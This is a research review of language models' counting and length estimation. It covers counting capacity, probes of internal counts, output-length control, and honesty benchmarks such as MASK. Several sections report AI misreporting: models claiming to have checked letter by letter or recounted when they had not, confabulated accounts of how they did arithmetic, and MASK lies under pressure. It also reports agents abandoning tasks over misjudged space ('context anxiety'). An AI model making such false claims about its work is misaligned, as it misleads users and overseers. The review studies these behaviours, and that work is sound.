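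The edit would have to be made at the end of the line rather than at the question, because the model has to look back at the line to find the count. Random edits of the same size would show whether the answer changes only because the activations are disturbed. The test should also have the model give an approximate range, since the count may be accurate only to within a few characters. Dai and Fan suggest that writing out a multi-digit number may introduce its own errors, and they had models answer in words or give only the last digit. The same variations would help here.

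Llama 3.1 8B would be a practical choice, because its weights are public and Todd and colleagues have already located its count. A weaker version of the test would not need access to activations. Researchers could insert "@@" into a line and check whether the length the model states falls along with the probability of a line break.

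## Estimating the length of long sequences, prompts and answers

People often ask a chatbot to keep an answer under 300 words, and software agents that work for hours have to judge how much of their context they have filled. These lengths are hundreds or thousands of tokens, while the probing studies used lists of 3 to 15 items. Models' errors grow with length over this range, and a wrong estimate can affect what an agent does next.

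### How far models can count

Dai and Fan (2026) measured how far 205 models could count without tools. They gave each model a string such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many a's it contained. They started with one item and added one at a time, asking once at each length. They accepted only exact answers.

They call the length at which a model stops being right most of the time its counting capacity. The first wrong answer would be a poor measure of this, because nearly every model made an isolated slip and then answered correctly at greater lengths. Dai and Fan instead look for the cut that best divides a model's record into a mostly right part and a mostly wrong part. For a scan of n lengths with a cut after length k, let c₁ be the number of correct answers up to the cut and c₂ the number beyond it. The accuracy on each side is then p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), and the cut fits the record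 with a log-likelihood of

ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

The counting capacity is the k with the highest value, provided that p₁ is above one half, p₂ is below one half, and the fit with two accuracies beats a fit with a single accuracy by more than ln n.

Suppose a model is right at 48 of the first 50 lengths and 3 of the next 50. A cut at 50 gives accuracies of 0.96 and 0.06 and a log-likelihood of −19.7, while a single accuracy of 0.51 for all 100 lengths gives −69.3. The difference of almost 50 is far above the threshold of ln 100 (4.6), so the model's capacity is 50 if no other cut fits better. Most real records were about this clear, with accuracy staying close to 100% and then collapsing over a span of roughly a tenth of the capacity.

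The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning reached 89. The table lists some of the models that Dai and Fan tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
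| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Small differences in the table mean little, because two scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%. This variation is much too small to explain the drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, so a newer model can count far worse than its predecessor. The median rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. The 2023 median comes from only four models, and the median for 2024 was 27.

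Capacity also depends on what the model has to count. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 a's separated by commas, 42 separated by spaces and 19 separated by section signs (§). Tokenization doesn't explain these differences well. In 176 scans of 16 models, the number of tokens per item accounted for about 1% of the variation within a model. For one model, the section sign added only a tenth of a token per item but reduced its capacity by three-quarters.

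### Errors of exactly one hundred

When a length exceeds their capacity, models make two kinds of large error. Some answers are off by a round amount, often exactly 100. Others look like guesses, because the model gives the same round number for a range of lengths.

Errors of exactly 100 suggest that a model has lost one part of the count and kept the rest. In the clearest example, a scan of odd lengths up to 479, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors beyond its capacity, and 32 of those answers were exactly 100 too low. When Dai and Fan asked for only the last digit of the count, the model was right 233 times out of 240, whereas guessing among odd digits would be right one time in five.

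The model might have reached the correct count and dropped a hundred while writing it down. To test this, Dai and Fan asked for the number in English words and then as separate digits. The error persisted, with the model answering "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 items, so the hundred must have been lost before the final answer. The loss could still have occurred in the chain of thought, because Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons before it answers. No model that answers immediately counted far enough for a comparison.

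### Why reasoning seldom helps

Reasoning made a large difference to letter counting, and listing the items almost eliminated errors on short lists. But when Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off on strings of identical items, the median gain from reasoning was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Seven models increased their capacity by more than half, and two lost more than a third. Several of the seven were DeepSeek models that could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning. Sixteen models ran out of tokens while reasoning, but giving them four times as many raised the median gain only to one item.

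Dai and Fan argue that models miscount because they can't tell which of several hundred identical a's they have reached. When a model writes "strawberry" as "s 1, t 2, r 3", it can match each number to a letter in the word. But if it writes "a 1, a 2, a 3", nothing ties the number 214 to a particular a in the prompt, so the model may only be counting the items in its own list. Among 697 chains of thought that led to wrong answers, 96 continued past the true end of the sequence and 125 stopped at a round number. In 434 of the 697, the final answer did not follow from the visible reasoning.

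Two further tests support this account. Claude Sonnet 5, whose capacity was 89, could follow a chain of about 300 links of the form "this word points to that word", in which every link was different. It could also correctly copy strings of up to 448 identical items. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied correctly up to 420 items, then began to leave out blocks of 50 to 200. Copying requires no arithmetic, so at least part of the problem is keeping track of position among identical items.

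Counting a's is an artificial task, but Dai and Fan suggest that it measures an ability that long projects require. They compared capacity with 66 benchmarks. Capacity correlated well with the evaluation organisation METR's estimates of how long a task each model can complete, and the correlation was still 0.74 after they accounted for general capability. That figure is based on only 24 models, and Dai and Fan don't claim that a model has to count well to work well as an agent.

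### Words and characters in three languages

Ordinary text has few long runs of identical items, so reasoning should help more there. In *TASE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models on ten tasks in English, Chinese and Korean. In one task, models either state the length of a text or write a text of an exact length. Lengths range from 5 to 254, counted in words for English and in characters for Chinese and Korean. Zhao and colleagues call these units tokens, but they are not the tokens a model's tokenizer produces.

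| | Length task | All tasks, English | All tasks, Chinese | All tasks, Korean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 98.2% | 91.5% | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| o3 | 93.7% | 86.7% | 69.1% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 60.1% | 59.7% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 58.4% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.7% | 45.0% | 36.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 39.9% | 27.9% | 25.8% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost as well as people on the length task, and its score fits Dai and Fan's explanation. Its capacity for identical items was 103, and about 60% of the lengths in TASE are greater. If the same limit applied to varied text, o3 could not have come close to 94%. Claude Opus 4 had the highest capacity for identical items but scored poorly on varied text, so being good at one kind of counting evidently doesn't make a model good at the other.

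Most models did best in English and worst in Korean. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training data, tokenizers that suit alphabets better, and the structure of the scripts, but their experiment can't separate these causes. The language scores also cover all ten tasks, some of which differ between languages. For example, the English version of one task is about letters in words, while the Chinese version is about components of characters. These results date from 2025, and the companies have released much stronger models since.

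### The count at the final token

When a model miscounts, its activations still contain some information about the total. Dai and Fan fitted linear probes to six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. For counts within a model's capacity, a probe on the early layers at the last token of the prompt gave exactly the right count 69% to 96% of the time. Accuracy at the last layer was 20 to 50 percentage points lower. For counts beyond the model's capacity, the early layers' estimates still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while the last layer's estimates fell as the count rose.

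The probes on short lists may have decoded only the last token's position. To check for this, Dai and Fan mixed the a's with other items, so that the number of a's and the length of the string varied separately. Probes could decode both quantities, along nearly perpendicular directions. The models themselves gave the right count only 10% to 48% of the time, even for totals they handled easily when all the items were identical. For three of the six models, the probe was exactly right more often than the model.

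Yet editing the readable count at the final token almost never changed the answer. When Dai and Fan instead copied in all the final-layer activations at that token from a run on another string, the first token of that run's answer carried over. This worked just as well when they reset the readable count to its original value, so the answer must depend on other information at that position.

Editing the count earlier in the text had more effect. In three of the six models, raising it by one at every item, from the middle layers onward, raised the answer by 0.2 to 0.5. Random edits of the same size did little, and the effect of raising the count almost disappeared beyond the model's capacity. In these three models, the count seems to build up across the items, and the middle layers read it from there. The probes on short lists were applied only at the final position, so the count they detected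 may be a leftover that no later layer reads.

Another experiment left the text unchanged but replaced the activations at the last 8 to 12 items with those from a string of a different length. More items followed. In 10 of 13 cases, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b continued counting from the other string's total. Its answer depended on the information stored in its activations, even when that information conflicted with the text.

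### How long is this prompt?

Models are also poor at estimating the length of a prompt in tokens, at least for longer prompts. Tokenization should not be an obstacle here, because models already track position in tokens.

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, tested how well models estimate the length of their input because they were building agents that edit their own context. Their system stores the context as a file, and the model can delete old search results from it or replace them with a summary. To do this at the right time, the model needs an estimate of how full the context is. In a test described in an appendix, they gave three models the same 50 inputs of different lengths and asked for the number of tokens in each. GPT-5.4's estimates were the closest, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's tended to be too low.

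For longer prompts, the models repeatedly gave the same few values, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens. Shao and colleagues suspect that these numbers come from token counts the models saw in training. If so, the models were partly repeating familiar numbers, and the apparent precision of their answers is misleading. The test covers only the models' answers, so their activations may still encode a better estimate.

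The estimates improved when the researchers told the models the token count after 25%, 50% or 75% of the input, and later hints helped more. After a hint at 75%, only the last quarter is left to estimate, so even a 40% error on that quarter is an error of 10% on the whole prompt. The improvement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models got better at measuring text. Hints are still an easy and effective remedy for an agent, because the software around the model can count tokens exactly. Shao and colleagues' own system reminds the model to edit its context when it has about 2,000 tokens left.

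### How long was that answer?

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested how well models estimate the length of text they have written themselves. They had two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B summarise US government reports, with target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. For all three models, the errors grew with the length of the summary, and the same happened when the unit was words or sentences.

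The model received each summary as ordinary text in a new prompt, so it no longer had any of the activations from writing it. The experiment therefore measures how well a model estimates the length of a text in its own style. It can't show whether a model keeps a better count while writing.

Estimating length and controlling it seem to be related. Llama was much better at estimating length in words than in tokens, and it kept to word limits better than to token limits. To see whether an accurate count would help, Xiao and colleagues interrupted the models at the end of each sentence and inserted the number of tokens, words or sentences written so far. The prompt explained what the number meant, and the models received no further training.

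On the government reports, for example, Qwen3 8B's summaries missed the requested number of tokens by an average of 52.0 with the usual prompt and 22.8 with the running count. The targets ranged from 100 to 400 in steps of 50 and averaged 250, so the average error fell from about 21% of the average target to about 9%. The share of summaries within 10 tokens of the target rose from 15.2% to 58.2%, while a quality score from another model fell from 4.96 to 4.84 out of 5.

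With a running count, the model doesn't have to measure the text it has written, but at the end of each sentence it still has to estimate whether another will fit, because it can't see the next count until that sentence is finished. When the limit is expressed in sentences, the model doesn't need this estimate, and Qwen3 8B's average error fell from 3.8 sentences to 0.6.

The smaller Qwen3 4B benefited less. The share of its summaries within 10 tokens of the target rose from 11.9% to 21.4%, but its average error also rose slightly, from 58.2 to 61.3 tokens, so the other summaries must have missed by more than before. The method can also make answers worse. When Qwen3 8B answered general questions under a token limit, its quality score fell from 7.8 to 6.8 out of 10, because the model sometimes reached the required length at the expense of the content. After fine-tuning on answers with running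 counts, it scored 8.0 and missed the target by only 16 tokens on average.

### Acting on a wrong estimate

An agent that underestimates its remaining space may change its plan for no good reason. For example, if it has room for 50,000 more tokens but estimates 5,000, it may skip checks, summarise work it still needs in full, or declare the task too long and stop. If its estimate is too high, it may start something it has no room to finish.

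The software company Cognition coined the term "context anxiety" for the first kind of behaviour after seeing it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The name doesn't imply that the model feels anything. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses it for cases in which a model mentions in its reasoning that the answer would be too long to write out. The researchers gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and required them to write down every move. With n disks, the puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks require 127 moves and 12 require 4,095.

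Other language models then checked the reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long. Where a model failed after making such a statement, Igbinedion and colleagues attributed the failure to context anxiety. These cases made up 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The classification is fairly noisy. It had a false positive rate of 21% and missed 20% of the real cases when compared with the consensus of three people on 50 examples.

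Answers with such statements were correct less often, by 15 percentage points after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Correct answers were also 54% longer. In a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, answers with such statements were again less accurate, but the correct answers were shorter. The link with accuracy therefore looks more robust than the link with length.

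Igbinedion and colleagues trace the behaviour to poor estimates of length. They showed each model its finished solution and asked how many tokens it contained. Models overestimated by 24% when they had mentioned a lack of space in their reasoning, and underestimated by 19% when they had not. This is a correlation, and the estimate came after the decision it is supposed to explain. An abandoned solution is also shorter than a complete one, which could inflate the estimate if the model based it on the length of a complete one.

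Some of the models' concerns were also justified. By the paper's figures, a move takes about 25 tokens with Claude's tokenizer, so the 12-disk puzzle requires roughly 102,000 tokens, more than the Claude models' limit of 64,000. A Claude model that stopped because the answer would not fit was right, although the study treats all its puzzles as small enough to fit. The 10-disk answer takes only about 26,000 tokens, so the limit doesn't explain refusals on the easier puzzles.

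Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to mention a lack of space. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on reasoning that led to correct solutions and never mentioned a lack of space. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles odd numbers. With 7 disks, the rate of such statements fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one more correct answer out of 30. Accuracy rose more on small grids in the shortest-path task, from 3.3% to 30%. The selection of training examples mattered, since fine-tuning on all correct solutions, including those that mentioned a lack of space, lowered accuracy on the 5-disk puzzle from 76.7% to 46.7%.

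A more direct test would keep the real limit fixed and vary only what the agent believes about it. Researchers could show the agent a false count of the remaining tokens and record whether it stops earlier, shortens its work or starts to summarise. If its behaviour followed the displayed count, that would show a false belief about the remaining space is enough to cause these changes.

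## Claims to have counted, checked or changed text

A model that miscounts may also misreport how it reached its answer. It may claim to have gone through a word letter by letter, double-checked a total or replaced a word when it did not. These claims are about what the model did, so a correct answer doesn't make them true. A model can also make a false claim of this kind without intending to deceive.

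### Three e's in "seventeen"

On September 13, 2026, a TikTok creator known as Husk posted a clip in which he asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's "seventeen" has. It answered three, as Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (2026). ChatGPT then spelled the word correctly, with all four e's, but still gave the count as three. Husk corrected it several times, but it never changed its answer. It also named GPT-6 as its underlying model.

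Husk posts a ChatGPT failure every day, according to Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026), so we can't tell from the clip how often voice mode makes such mistakes. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* describes an earlier mistake in July, when the voice model had just come out. Husk asked the same question, and the model answered "two".

The claim about GPT-6 was wrong too. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that voice mode still ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can delegate questions to more powerful models but had not done so in the clip. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the voice model handles the conversation and passes questions that need a web search or deeper reasoning to another model. At launch this was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI planned to replace as newer models came out. By September the model in the background may have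 been GPT-6, in which case the voice model named another part of the same product. A model can only give a name for itself that comes from its training or its instructions.

Delegating the question would have been a real check, because a different model would have counted the letters. Husk asked why a user's objection didn't trigger the delegation, and the employee conceded it was a good point.

### What tokenization can explain in a speech model

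The original voice mode turned speech into text, gave the text to an ordinary language model and read the reply aloud, so the usual account of tokenization applied to it. Uberti and Malkani (2026) write in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that audio flows directly into and out of GPT-Live-1, while a separate server works out the written transcript. They mention tokens but don't explain whether these stand for text, sound or both, so outsiders don't know in what form "seventeen" reaches the model.

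If the tokens stand for sound, they hide the letters in another way. The spoken word has three vowel sounds, and its last two e's share one of them, so a model that counted sounds would answer "three". This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the answer "two" in July.

Whatever the tokens stand for, the model's answer can't have persisted just because tokenization hid the letters. The model had just spelled the word aloud, so it could retrieve the letters, and its own spelling was presumably in its context. Text chatbots have made the same mistake. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, an August 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a conversation in which the user spells out "strawberry" and counts the r's along the way. ChatGPT replied that the user had cleverly split up the word to make it look like there were three r's, but that there were still two.

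The voice model may have been unable to count the e's it had listed, or it may have encoded "four" but still output "three". It may also have been repeating its earlier answers, since each "three" in a conversation makes another more likely. This last explanation best fits its persistence, but one clip isn't enough to rule out the others. Starting a new conversation with the spelled-out letters would help test this, and it requires no access to the model's activations. If the model then output "four", its earlier answers probably caused the error.

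### Claiming a check

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a Gizmodo journalist asked it how many US states have an r in their names. The article, *ChatGPT Is Still a Bullshit Machine*, reports that GPT-5 gave the right number, 21, but wrongly listed Illinois, Massachusetts and Minnesota. When the journalist asked about Minnesota, its reply described the inclusion as a mistake and lowered the total to 20.

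The journalist then made false corrections, first telling GPT-5 that Vermont has no r. GPT-5 agreed. It also agreed that Oregon has no r, and added that the letter turns out to be missing "when you check letter by letter". The reply contained no such check. GPT-5 may have done some hidden reasoning, but a real letter-by-letter check would have found the r in second place.

Soon afterwards, GPT-5 gave a "double-checked" total of 18. It had tracked the conversation correctly, since 18 is 21 minus the three states it had conceded, but it had not rechecked the names, or it would have restored Vermont and Oregon.

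GPT-5 handled Alaska better. When the journalist suggested that Alaska has an r, it wrote out the letters, found none, and kept that answer through three more attempts to change its mind. Writing out the letters may not explain the improvement, because this time the journalist was asking it to add a letter instead of removing one. But a reader can verify the Alaska check from the reply itself, whereas the Oregon reply contains only a phrase about checking, which a model can pick up from the way people concede a point.

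### Word-by-word counts

A model can also make mistakes when it shows its work. In December 2024, Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* asked GPT-4o to count the e's in the first sentence of the US Declaration of Independence, which has 71 words and 50 e's. The model listed counts word by word, got ten of them wrong, and gave a total of 56. It counted one e too many in "becomes", "dissolve", "connected", "separate", "Nature", "Nature's", "causes" and "separation", and one too few in "necessary" and "powers".

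Language Log added up the list, got 55 and concluded that the model had also failed at addition, though it acknowledged that its own sum might be wrong. That is quite possible. The ten errors put the total six above the true count, so if the list covered every word with an e, it would add up to 56. It would add up to 55 only if it also left out a word with one e. The model did skip words, but the six missing near the start ("in", "of", "human", "it", "for" and "to") have no e's.

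Either way, the total is within one of the list's sum but six away from the correct count. The model therefore seems to have based its answer on the list by adding up the entries. The list split the sentence into words but didn't split the words into letters, so for each entry the model still had to count, in one step, letters it couldn't see. Tokenization can help explain the errors in those entries.

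When Language Log asked again, ChatGPT answered 50 and supplied a short Python program that works. The post doesn't establish whether it ran the program before answering, and including code in a reply doesn't prove that it did.

Tokenization explains less well the errors that Grok, xAI's chatbot, made in a similar test later that month. In Language Log's *Grok (mis-)counting letters again* (2024), Grok counted 4 h's in the same sentence and then, when asked more explicitly, 17. The correct count is 27. Grok also miscounted the words "the" and "of", which are so common that tokenizers normally give each its own token.

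Some false claims are about whether a text follows an instruction. Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* (2025) discusses a test by the news site Ars Technica, which asked for a paragraph where the second letters of the sentences spell "CODE". DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT o1, Gemini and GPT-4o all used the first letters and presented them as the second. The more expensive o1 pro succeeded after over four minutes of reasoning.

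Puzzles that use first letters are common, so the models may have written the familiar kind and then described the result in the words of the request. Tokenization could also have contributed by hiding letters, because Hiraoka and Inui found that a token's first letter is easier to recover from its embedding than later ones. Either explanation could be true even if the models never compared the finished paragraph with the instruction.

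### Phantom edits

A model can also change the tokens in a text without changing what the reader sees. "Unbelievable" can be one token or three ("un", "bel" and "ievable"), so a model told to replace the word could write the same word in different tokens. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) call this a phantom edit in *Say Anything but This*.

They took news articles of 100 to 600 words and put brackets around 5% of the words, leaving out very common ones like "the". They then told open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 270 million to 30 billion parameters, to replace the bracketed words and nothing else. They sorted more than 11,000 attempts into three groups:

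- **Replaced:** the model wrote a different word.
- **Unchanged:** it wrote the same word in the same tokens.
- **Different:** it wrote the same word in different tokens.

Phantom edits, the "different" group, occurred in every model family and at every size. Ayoobi and colleagues examined Gemma 3 4B's phantom edits more closely. The percentages below are shares of those edits, not of all the model's attempts.

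| Change in the number of tokens | Share of phantom edits |
| --- | --- |
| Same number | about 78% |
| More tokens | 19.7% |
| Fewer tokens | 2.3% |

In 72.2% of the phantom edits, a single token was replaced by another single token. Ayoobi and colleagues attribute these mainly to words that have one token with a leading space and another without. In their view, the model "believes" it has made the replacement because the token IDs differ, and fails to recognise that both tokens spell the same word.

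Plain copying could produce much of this pattern. A word directly after an opening bracket usually gets the token without a leading space, while the same word in running text gets the token with one. A model that copies the word but drops the bracket will therefore change the token. The study has no control for this, such as asking the same models to copy the articles without the brackets and counting how many tokens change. If the rate were similar, most phantom edits would be failures to replace a word, like the cases where the token stayed the same.

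The splits also have a simple explanation. Gemma's phantom edits were far more likely to add tokens than to remove them, but most of the words in the "different" group started as a single token, so they couldn't be reduced to fewer. The researchers also sampled tokens at a temperature of 1, which is fairly random. If "un" happens to be sampled, the most likely continuation may be the rest of the word the model was copying.

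Ayoobi and colleagues also blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. Phantom edits then fell to between 0% and 5% of attempts, and most models also left fewer words unchanged. The researchers conclude that the models could already find proper replacements. But blocking the tokens that spell a word makes it harder to write that word for any reason, so phantom edits would also fall if the models were merely copying. The drop in unchanged words is more interesting, though blocking could also cause this if copying those words required any of the blocked tokens.

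The task also did not ask the models whether they had replaced the words, so the study contains no self-reports and no evidence that the models believed they had. A follow-up could ask each model to list the words it changed. If models listed phantom edits more often than words they had left in the same tokens, the difference in tokens would be affecting their reports. If they listed both equally often, they would probably be repeating the instruction.

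### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To show that an account of a method is false, researchers need to know the real method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the method Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the model estimates that the sum is near 92, another determines that its last digit is 5, and together they give 95.

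When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. This method would give the right answer, but the model's account was a confabulation, because it didn't match what the researchers found in the model's activations.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to do arithmetic separately from learning to explain it. It learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but it had to develop its own method for doing the sums. Nobody knew that method, so nobody could have written an explanation of it for the model to learn from. Some of the intermediate results were probably still readable by attention when the researchers asked their question, but nothing in training would have rewarded the model for using them.

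The reply can be read more charitably as an explanation of how to do the addition, which is often what people want when they ask "How did you get that?" The schoolbook method it describes is correct and easy to follow. But the wording ("I added", "carried the 1") presents the method as a report of what the model did, and that report is inaccurate.

Other models don't seem to use the schoolbook method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on it, much as one adds hours on a clock face. If one of these models did a sum this way, a claim that it had carried the 1 would also be false.

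### When written steps constrain the answer

Claude described carrying the 1 only after it had answered, so the description can't have affected the answer. Steps written before an answer can affect it, but a model may still not use them. In many of the wrong answers that Dai and Fan examined, the final count didn't follow from the steps.

Anthropic's researchers compared Claude's written steps with its internal processing in three cases. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, they found activity that represented the intermediate step, the square root of 64, which matched the written reasoning. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. When they supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

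The evidence for the matching steps is stronger than the evidence that no calculation took place. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, so it could have missed a calculation. In the hinted case, the researchers could trace the steps back to the hint, so that finding doesn't depend on failing to detect something. The hinted case also resembles GPT-5's check on Oregon, where the model gave a reason for a conclusion the user had supplied.

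Outsiders can test whether a model uses its written steps by changing one and letting the model continue. Suppose a model counts the r's in "strawberry" with a running total, and researchers change the last total from 3 to 5. If the model answers "five", it is using the total. If it still answers "three", it may have corrected the error, or it may have reached its answer without the steps. Testing a word that the model usually miscounts without written steps would help to separate these two explanations, because a correct answer would then have to come from the steps.

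Steps are most likely to matter when they contain something the model can't easily work out all at once, such as the letters of a word. Checking again adds little if the model only repeats its earlier result. A Language Log reader posted a reply from DeepSeek that contains both kinds of step. DeepSeek wrote out "strawberry" one letter at a time, marked each letter as an r or not, and reached a total of three. Under a new heading about verifying the count, it repeated the same three positions and said the total was confirmed. It later claimed to have "recounted", although it had not gone through the letters a second time.

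## Honesty tests that must tell a lie from a mistake

A model that says "strawberry" has two r's is wrong, but it isn't necessarily lying. A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants someone else to believe. An honesty test therefore has to establish what a model believes as well as what it says. This is difficult with miscounts, because a model's answer, its activations and its explanation of how it counted can all be inconsistent with one another.

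### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test around this definition. They argue that many earlier honesty tests really measured accuracy, so a model that knew more facts looked more honest. MASK has 1,500 examples, most of them about a proposition that researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A typical example runs as follows:

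1. The model receives a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement. Its reply is the statement.
2. The model also receives neutral questions about the same proposition, three times over. Yes-or-no propositions get two further, indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they don't, the model has no belief on the matter.
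3. Another language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition. Vague replies get no value.
4. A program compares the values. If the statement differs from the belief, the example counts as a lie. If the belief differs from the truth, it counts as an inaccuracy.

Evasive replies and missing beliefs don't count as lies. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Accurate belief |
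| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.7% | 42.9% | 32.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| o3-mini | 19.6% | 48.6% | 31.8% | 63.3% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about the models people use now. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The scoring method explains part of the negative correlation. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. Llama 3.2 1B gets 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4%, mainly because the smaller model rarely gives both a clear statement and a consistent belief that could conflict. When Ren and colleagues left out examples where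 a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative.

Under these rules, a model that answers "two" every time is honest but inaccurate. If it answers "two" on some attempts and "three" on others, it counts as having no belief, so it can't lie about the count. This seems the right way to treat a miscount, provided that both prompts allow the same kind of answer. GPT-5.4 miscounts the w's in "waspbewwy" when it answers at once but counts them correctly when it reasons first. If the neutral question left room to spell out the word and the pressure prompt demanded only a number, the pressure prompt would be the harder task, and the test would record the resulting mistake as a lie.

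MASK's definition of lying includes an intention to mislead, but the test doesn't check for one. It relies on realistic prompts that give the model something to gain. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that such prompts are enough. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent, and the President asks whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but it also described its posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as fiction.

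When they asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use, most of the models rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications, though the question itself may have made them more suspicious. Ren and colleagues have evidence on the other side. When they took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its earlier statement was a lie, its answers matched MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. But a model that was only playing a role would also admit afterwards that what it said was false, so this result fits both readings.

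A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning, although it easily dropped roles that the prompt presented as pretence. They think the prompt had changed its belief about its identity. Because prompts can change beliefs, MASK leaves out those that offer new evidence. GPT-5's concession that Vermont has no r would be hard to classify, because the user's correction both put pressure on the model and looked like evidence.

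### Four standards for one false statement

"Strawberry has two r's" can fail four standards. It may be untrue, differ from the model's answer to a neutral question, differ from the count a probe recovers, or come with a false claim to have checked. The table applies these standards to four models that give the same wrong answer.

| Situation | True? | Matches the neutral answer? | Matches the probe? | Claims a check it didn't make? |
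| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model always answers "two", and its activations encode "two" | no | yes | yes | no |
| The model always answers "two", but its activations encode "three" | no | yes | no | no |
| The model normally answers "three" but says "two" when the user insists | no | no | depends on whether the activations change | no |
| The model always answers "two" and adds that it went through the letters, which it didn't | no | yes | either | yes |

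The first model has made a mistake by any standard. The standards differ most on the second, which MASK would classify as honest and a detector based on the probe would classify as lying. MASK would classify the third as lying, though the model may only have accepted the user's word. The fourth model's count is an ordinary mistake, but its claim about checking is false, and none of the first three standards detects that. A model that says "three, I checked letter by letter" without having done so can pass all three.

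### How many miscounts would look like lies

The third standard is attractive for lie detection because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. A detector could compare the probe's count with the model's answer and report a lie whenever the probe is right and the answer is wrong. In the list-counting experiment by Ait Hou and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B miscounted 363 of 520 lists of common words, and the probe had the right count for 346 of those. The detector would report those 346 answers, 66.5% of the total, as lies, even though the prompt only asked how many items the list contained and gave the model no reason to mislead anyone.

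| Model | Wrong answers | Answers the detector would call lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 32B | 69.8% | 66.5% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60.8% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 42.5% | 37.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.8% |

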